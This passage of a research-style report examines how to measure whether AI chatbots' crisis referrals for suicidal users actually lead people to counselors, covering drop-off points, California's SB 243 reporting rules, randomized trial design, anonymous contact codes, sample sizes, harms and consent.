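Partnership on AI lists evaluating the outcomes that matter as one of the challenges AI companies still face. This is difficult partly because no single organization can observe a whole handoff. The developer can see the conversation, the crisis line knows who makes contact, and often only the user knows what happened afterwards.

### Where people can drop out

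A handoff has eight steps, and a user can drop out at any of them. The last column of the table uses invented numbers to track 1,000 at-risk users through these steps.

| Link | Who holds the data | What they could measure without exposing anyone | Users left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk recognized | Developer | Share of at-risk users recognized, from a reviewed sample without names | 900 |
| Help offered | Developer | Number of different users who got an offer | 850 |
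| Offer accepted | Developer | Share who said yes or tapped a button | 300 |
| Contact attempted | Developer, crisis line | Taps on a call or text button, and incoming contacts, including abandoned ones | 200 |
| Human reached | Crisis line | Number of contacts a counselor answered, and the wait | 160 |
| Person stays | Crisis line | Share of conversations that went beyond the first few messages | 130 |
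| Distress falls | Crisis line, user | Optional ratings before and after | 80 |
| Later care used | Health system, user | A survey or linked records, with the user's consent | 30 |

In this example, the developer's records show that 94% of the users it recognized as at risk got an offer of help, but only 16% of all users at risk reached a counselor. Offering help to the other 50 recognized users would lead about nine more people to reach a counselor, if they behaved like the rest. Raising the acceptance rate from 35% to 45% would add about 44. The second gain would probably be smaller in practice, because people who need persuading may be more likely to drop out later.

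The first link is hard to measure because developers can't easily find the people their software missed. In the earlier example of a detector for Trusted Contact, 150 of 988,665 unflagged users were at risk. Reviewers who checked 10,000 unflagged users at random would find one or two of those 150. They would find more by checking users the detector almost flagged.

An attempted contact can fail before it leaves the user's phone. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) reports three psychologists' scores for the crisis support in six AI mental health apps, including Wysa and Replika. The average was 24.9 points out of 65, and the best app got 40.3. Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, which makes its own mental health chatbot, so the scores call for some caution. Crisis resources were often hard to find behind the chat, and several apps sent users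 to outside websites with broken or inaccessible links. Developers can check every link and phone number daily without involving users.

Some successful handoffs bypass the crisis line. If a chatbot helps someone write to a friend or therapist, the crisis line has no record of it, so researchers can learn what happened only by asking the user.

### What crisis lines know about chatbot referrals

The Irish youth organization spunout, which runs a crisis text line, has noticed more young people contacting it on the advice of AI chatbots, according to Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*. These young people are more distressed than others and take longer to calm down. When the line can't calm someone, it brings in the emergency services.

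This could mean that chatbots make people worse or delay their search for human help. It could also mean that chatbots refer the right people, since they usually suggest a crisis line when someone seems to be in danger, while advertisements also reach people who aren't. To tell these apart, crisis line staff would need to know how the person felt before the chatbot conversation and how long it lasted.

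The increase in referrals is also hard to interpret because more young people now seek emotional help from chatbots. The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. If Irish use grew as fast, referrals could rise by almost half even if users were no more likely to follow them. Most of those who had sought help from a chatbot had told nobody, so counselors may not learn of a chatbot referral unless they ask.

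Crisis lines could easily ask people whether a chatbot referred them. spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026), which covers June 2020 to June 2025, reports how texters had heard of the line. The categories were a Google search, media or social media, a health professional, family or friends, school or college, and "other", with no separate category for chatbots. Only about 27,000 answers were recorded, one for every nine conversations, and the text and the chart give different percentages. Adding a chatbot category would be a good start, and lines could then ask whether the chatbot had only given the person a number or had also helped them make contact.

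### What California will count

California will soon collect data on referrals but not on whether anyone followed them. The law is the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243. It covers chatbots that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. From July 1, 2027, their operators must report three things to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year:

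1. how many times they issued a crisis referral in the previous calendar year
2. their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
3. their protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions with the user

The reports aren't allowed to include anything else, so operators can't use them to state how many different people they referred or how many made contact, even if they know. The office will post data from the reports online.

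The number of referrals can rise while the number of people who contact a crisis line stays the same. Suppose a chatbot refers 50,000 users once each, and 2,500 of them contact a line. The next year, the company makes the chatbot repeat the referral in every reply, so each user sees it six times. If the company counts every repeat, it will report 300,000 referrals, but still only 2,500 people will have contacted the line. The number of referrals also rises if the chatbot gains users or if its detector flags more harmless conversations. It could fall when the handoff improves, for example if the chatbot asks what is stopping the user from contacting the line instead of giving the number again.

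Counting referrals is still somewhat useful, because a sudden drop could mean a safeguard has broken. But someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives companies a strong incentive never to omit a referral, but little reason to find out whether referrals work.

According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would also have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and to have regular audits by an outside party. The public could then have compared the number of referrals with the number of conversations that called for one, and auditors could have looked for missed cases. But counting conversations about suicide would not have shown whether anyone reached a counselor either.

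A better rule would require companies to report how many different users they referred, how many tapped the button to call or text, and how many contacts crisis lines confirmed. Very small counts could stay unpublished to protect privacy. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that operators already need logs that can tally referrals accurately. Counting users as well as referrals should add little work.

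### Comparing two safe offers

A developer can test whether one offer works better than another by randomly assigning users to each, as long as both are safe. For example, everyone could get what a good chatbot already provides, which is an acknowledgment, a question about immediate danger and contact details for a crisis line in their country. Half would also get help writing their first message to the line. Anyone with a suicide attempt under way would get emergency help and stay out of the trial.

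The software should assign each account, rather than each conversation, to one kind of offer, so that someone who returns the next night gets the same kind. It should make this assignment before any crisis, as in the Koko trial. The researchers should then count every user who showed signs of danger, including those who left as soon as they saw the offer. Leaving them out would make an offer that drives people away look better than it is.

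Some improvements, such as a direct connection to crisis counselors, are hard to assign to individuals because a line may be able to staff them in only a few regions at first. In a staggered rollout, regions get the connection in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Gould and colleagues used this design for counselor training.

This design needs more people, because users in one region share a crisis line and its waiting times. In a simple comparison of regions with 100 users each, an intraclass correlation of only 0.01 would roughly double the number of users needed. The developer should release any new version of the chatbot in all regions on the same day. Otherwise the researchers might credit the connection with an improvement that came from the new version.

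### Counting contacts without names

Text lines already use a system that could count contacts anonymously. People reach the Irish line by texting HELLO to 50808. A chatbot could give each group in a trial a different first word, and the line could count how many conversations began with each. The word should be an ordinary one, because a parent or partner might see the message. Phone lines could use two numbers that lead to the same counselors. Everyone in a group would share the same word or number, so it would show which offer they received without identifying them.

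The crisis line should give the researchers only totals. If it sent individual records to the chatbot company, the company would learn which of its users had sought help for suicidal thoughts.

Codes will miss people who text HELLO from memory or call a different line. This does little harm if it happens equally in both groups, but the way the handoff is offered can make it unequal. If the chatbot writes the first message for one group, the code will already be in it, while the other group has to type it. The first group would then seem to make more contacts even if both groups actually made the same number. To prevent this, both groups should get a button that opens a message with the code filled in.

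Follow-up surveys can capture what codes miss, such as a message to a friend or a visit to a therapist. Users who agree could get a few questions the next day and again two weeks later. The survey should ask whether they spoke or exchanged messages with a person. Koko asked whether its users had "tried" a service, which made its result hard to interpret. Someone must also read the answers promptly, because a user might disclose a new crisis.

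Linking conversations to crisis line or medical records would reveal still more, but it would also intrude more on privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants in the Partnership on AI workshop wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation data and make it available to researchers. Such an organization could match records for users who consent, so neither the chatbot company nor the crisis line would need the other's files.

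### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 15% of users now follow a referral, close to the 14.3% of suicidal Lifeline callers who followed one to a new provider. Researchers want to know whether a better offer raises this to 20%. The number of people they need in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.15, p₂ is 0.20, and p̄ is their average, 0.175. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The top of the fraction is about 2.263 and the bottom is 0.0025, so each group needs about 905 people. If the researchers can reach only 60% of participants later, they need to enroll about 1,510 per group.

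| Follow-through now | With the better offer | People per group | If researchers reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 250 | 420 |
| 15% | 20% | 905 | 1,510 |
| 15% | 17.5% | 3,420 | 5,700 |
| 3% | 4% | 5,300 | 8,840 |

The last row may be the most realistic for hotline referrals, since none of the 53 chatbot users Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had contacted a helpline. Even that trial is small for a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT, but independent researchers would struggle to find so many people without a company's help.

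A larger starting sample makes up for missing answers, but it doesn't correct for differences in who answers. Suppose that each group has 1,500 people, that 15% of both groups contact a crisis line, and that 900 people in each group answer the survey. In the control group, people who made contact are as likely to answer as everyone else, so 135 of the 900 report a contact, or 15%. In the group given the new offer, 80% of those who made contact answer, perhaps because they are grateful for the extra help, so 180 of the 900 report a contact, or 20%. The offer seems to have increased contact, but it only changed who answered the survey. The main result should therefore come from the crisis line's count of codes, with the survey as a supplement.

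### Harms to watch for

A better offer could bring more people to a crisis line and still do harm, for instance by driving others away. In the Dutch trial of barrier reduction, somewhat more people dropped out when they got the longer messages. A chatbot user who closes the conversation may have given up or may be calling for help, and the developer can't tell which. But if more users leave in one group and the crisis line counts no more contacts from that group, the offer is probably driving people away.

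Researchers should also track false alarms, for example by letting users tap a button to say the chatbot has misunderstood them. Knysh and Pohrebniak warn that frequent false alarms could make people start ignoring safety messages. Their study can't show how common false alarms are, because the evaluators typed only unambiguous crisis messages.

Unwanted police contact is harder to track because it is rare. The Irish text line arranged 2,922 emergency interventions in 250,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Australia's Kids Helpline made 5,190 crisis interventions in 2025, about 4% of the more than 128,000 times it responded to young people, but Jones explains in *Youths reach breaking point before seeking counselling* that these interventions include contacting child protection authorities. Because lines count such cases differently, researchers should compare the two groups at the same line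 and record whether each person had agreed to the intervention.

Even then, there would be too few cases to compare the groups statistically. If each group had 905 people and 15% to 20% of them contacted the line, there would be about two emergency interventions per group at the Irish rate. A trial of this size couldn't detect a doubling of that rate, so independent reviewers should examine each case. If nobody in a group of 1,510 had an unwanted police visit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%.

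The risk of overloading crisis lines comes mainly after a trial succeeds, when the handoff is rolled out widely. Among 905 people, a rise in the contact rate from 15% to 20% would mean only about 45 more contacts. But if another 5% of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users in NPR's weekly estimate contacted a service, that would be about 67,500 more people a week worldwide. For comparison, 988 has averaged very roughly 80,000 calls a week since 2022.

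Some lines are already getting busier. The Irish text line had 52,748 conversations in 2025, 9.4% more than the year before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Text helpline sees record number of struggling people make contact*. Over its first five years, it connected 86% of texters in under five minutes. Researchers should monitor waiting times for everyone who contacts a line, because longer waits may harm people who have never used a chatbot. The company and the line should agree in advance on a waiting time at which the rollout pauses, and the company should help pay for more counselors.

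### Consent in a crisis

Researchers usually get people's informed consent before a study begins. Someone who is thinking about suicide may be unable to weigh a consent form, and showing one would delay help and might end the conversation. But without consent, users could feel betrayed if they later learned about the experiment, and the company could be criticized as Koko was in 2023.

US federal research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, a study involves minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. A study that compares two safe offers and counts only group totals might qualify. These rules don't cover most privately funded company research, so a company would usually have to volunteer for outside review. Researchers should always get explicit permission for surveys and record linkage, because both collect information about a person beyond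 the conversation.

The best time to ask is before a crisis, for instance when a user opens an account or sets up Trusted Contact. Users should be able to withdraw at any time without losing access to help. People who agree in advance may be less wary than those who don't, so the survey results might not apply to everyone.

Companies can defend running a trial on people whose lives may be at risk by comparing it with what they do now. Developers already change how their chatbots respond to suicidal users whenever they release a new model, usually for everyone at once and without a comparison group. In a trial, only half the users get the new reply, and researchers can find out if it is worse. This defense holds only if an independent board can stop the trial and the company commits beforehand to publishing the results, even if they are embarrassing.

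Teenagers are harder to study because asking their parents for permission could reveal what they are afraid to disclose. But excluding them would leave developers guessing about what helps them. An ethics board might reasonably allow a study that compares two safe offers without collecting names. Surveys and record linkage would need a separate decision, made with advice from young people who have been through a crisis.
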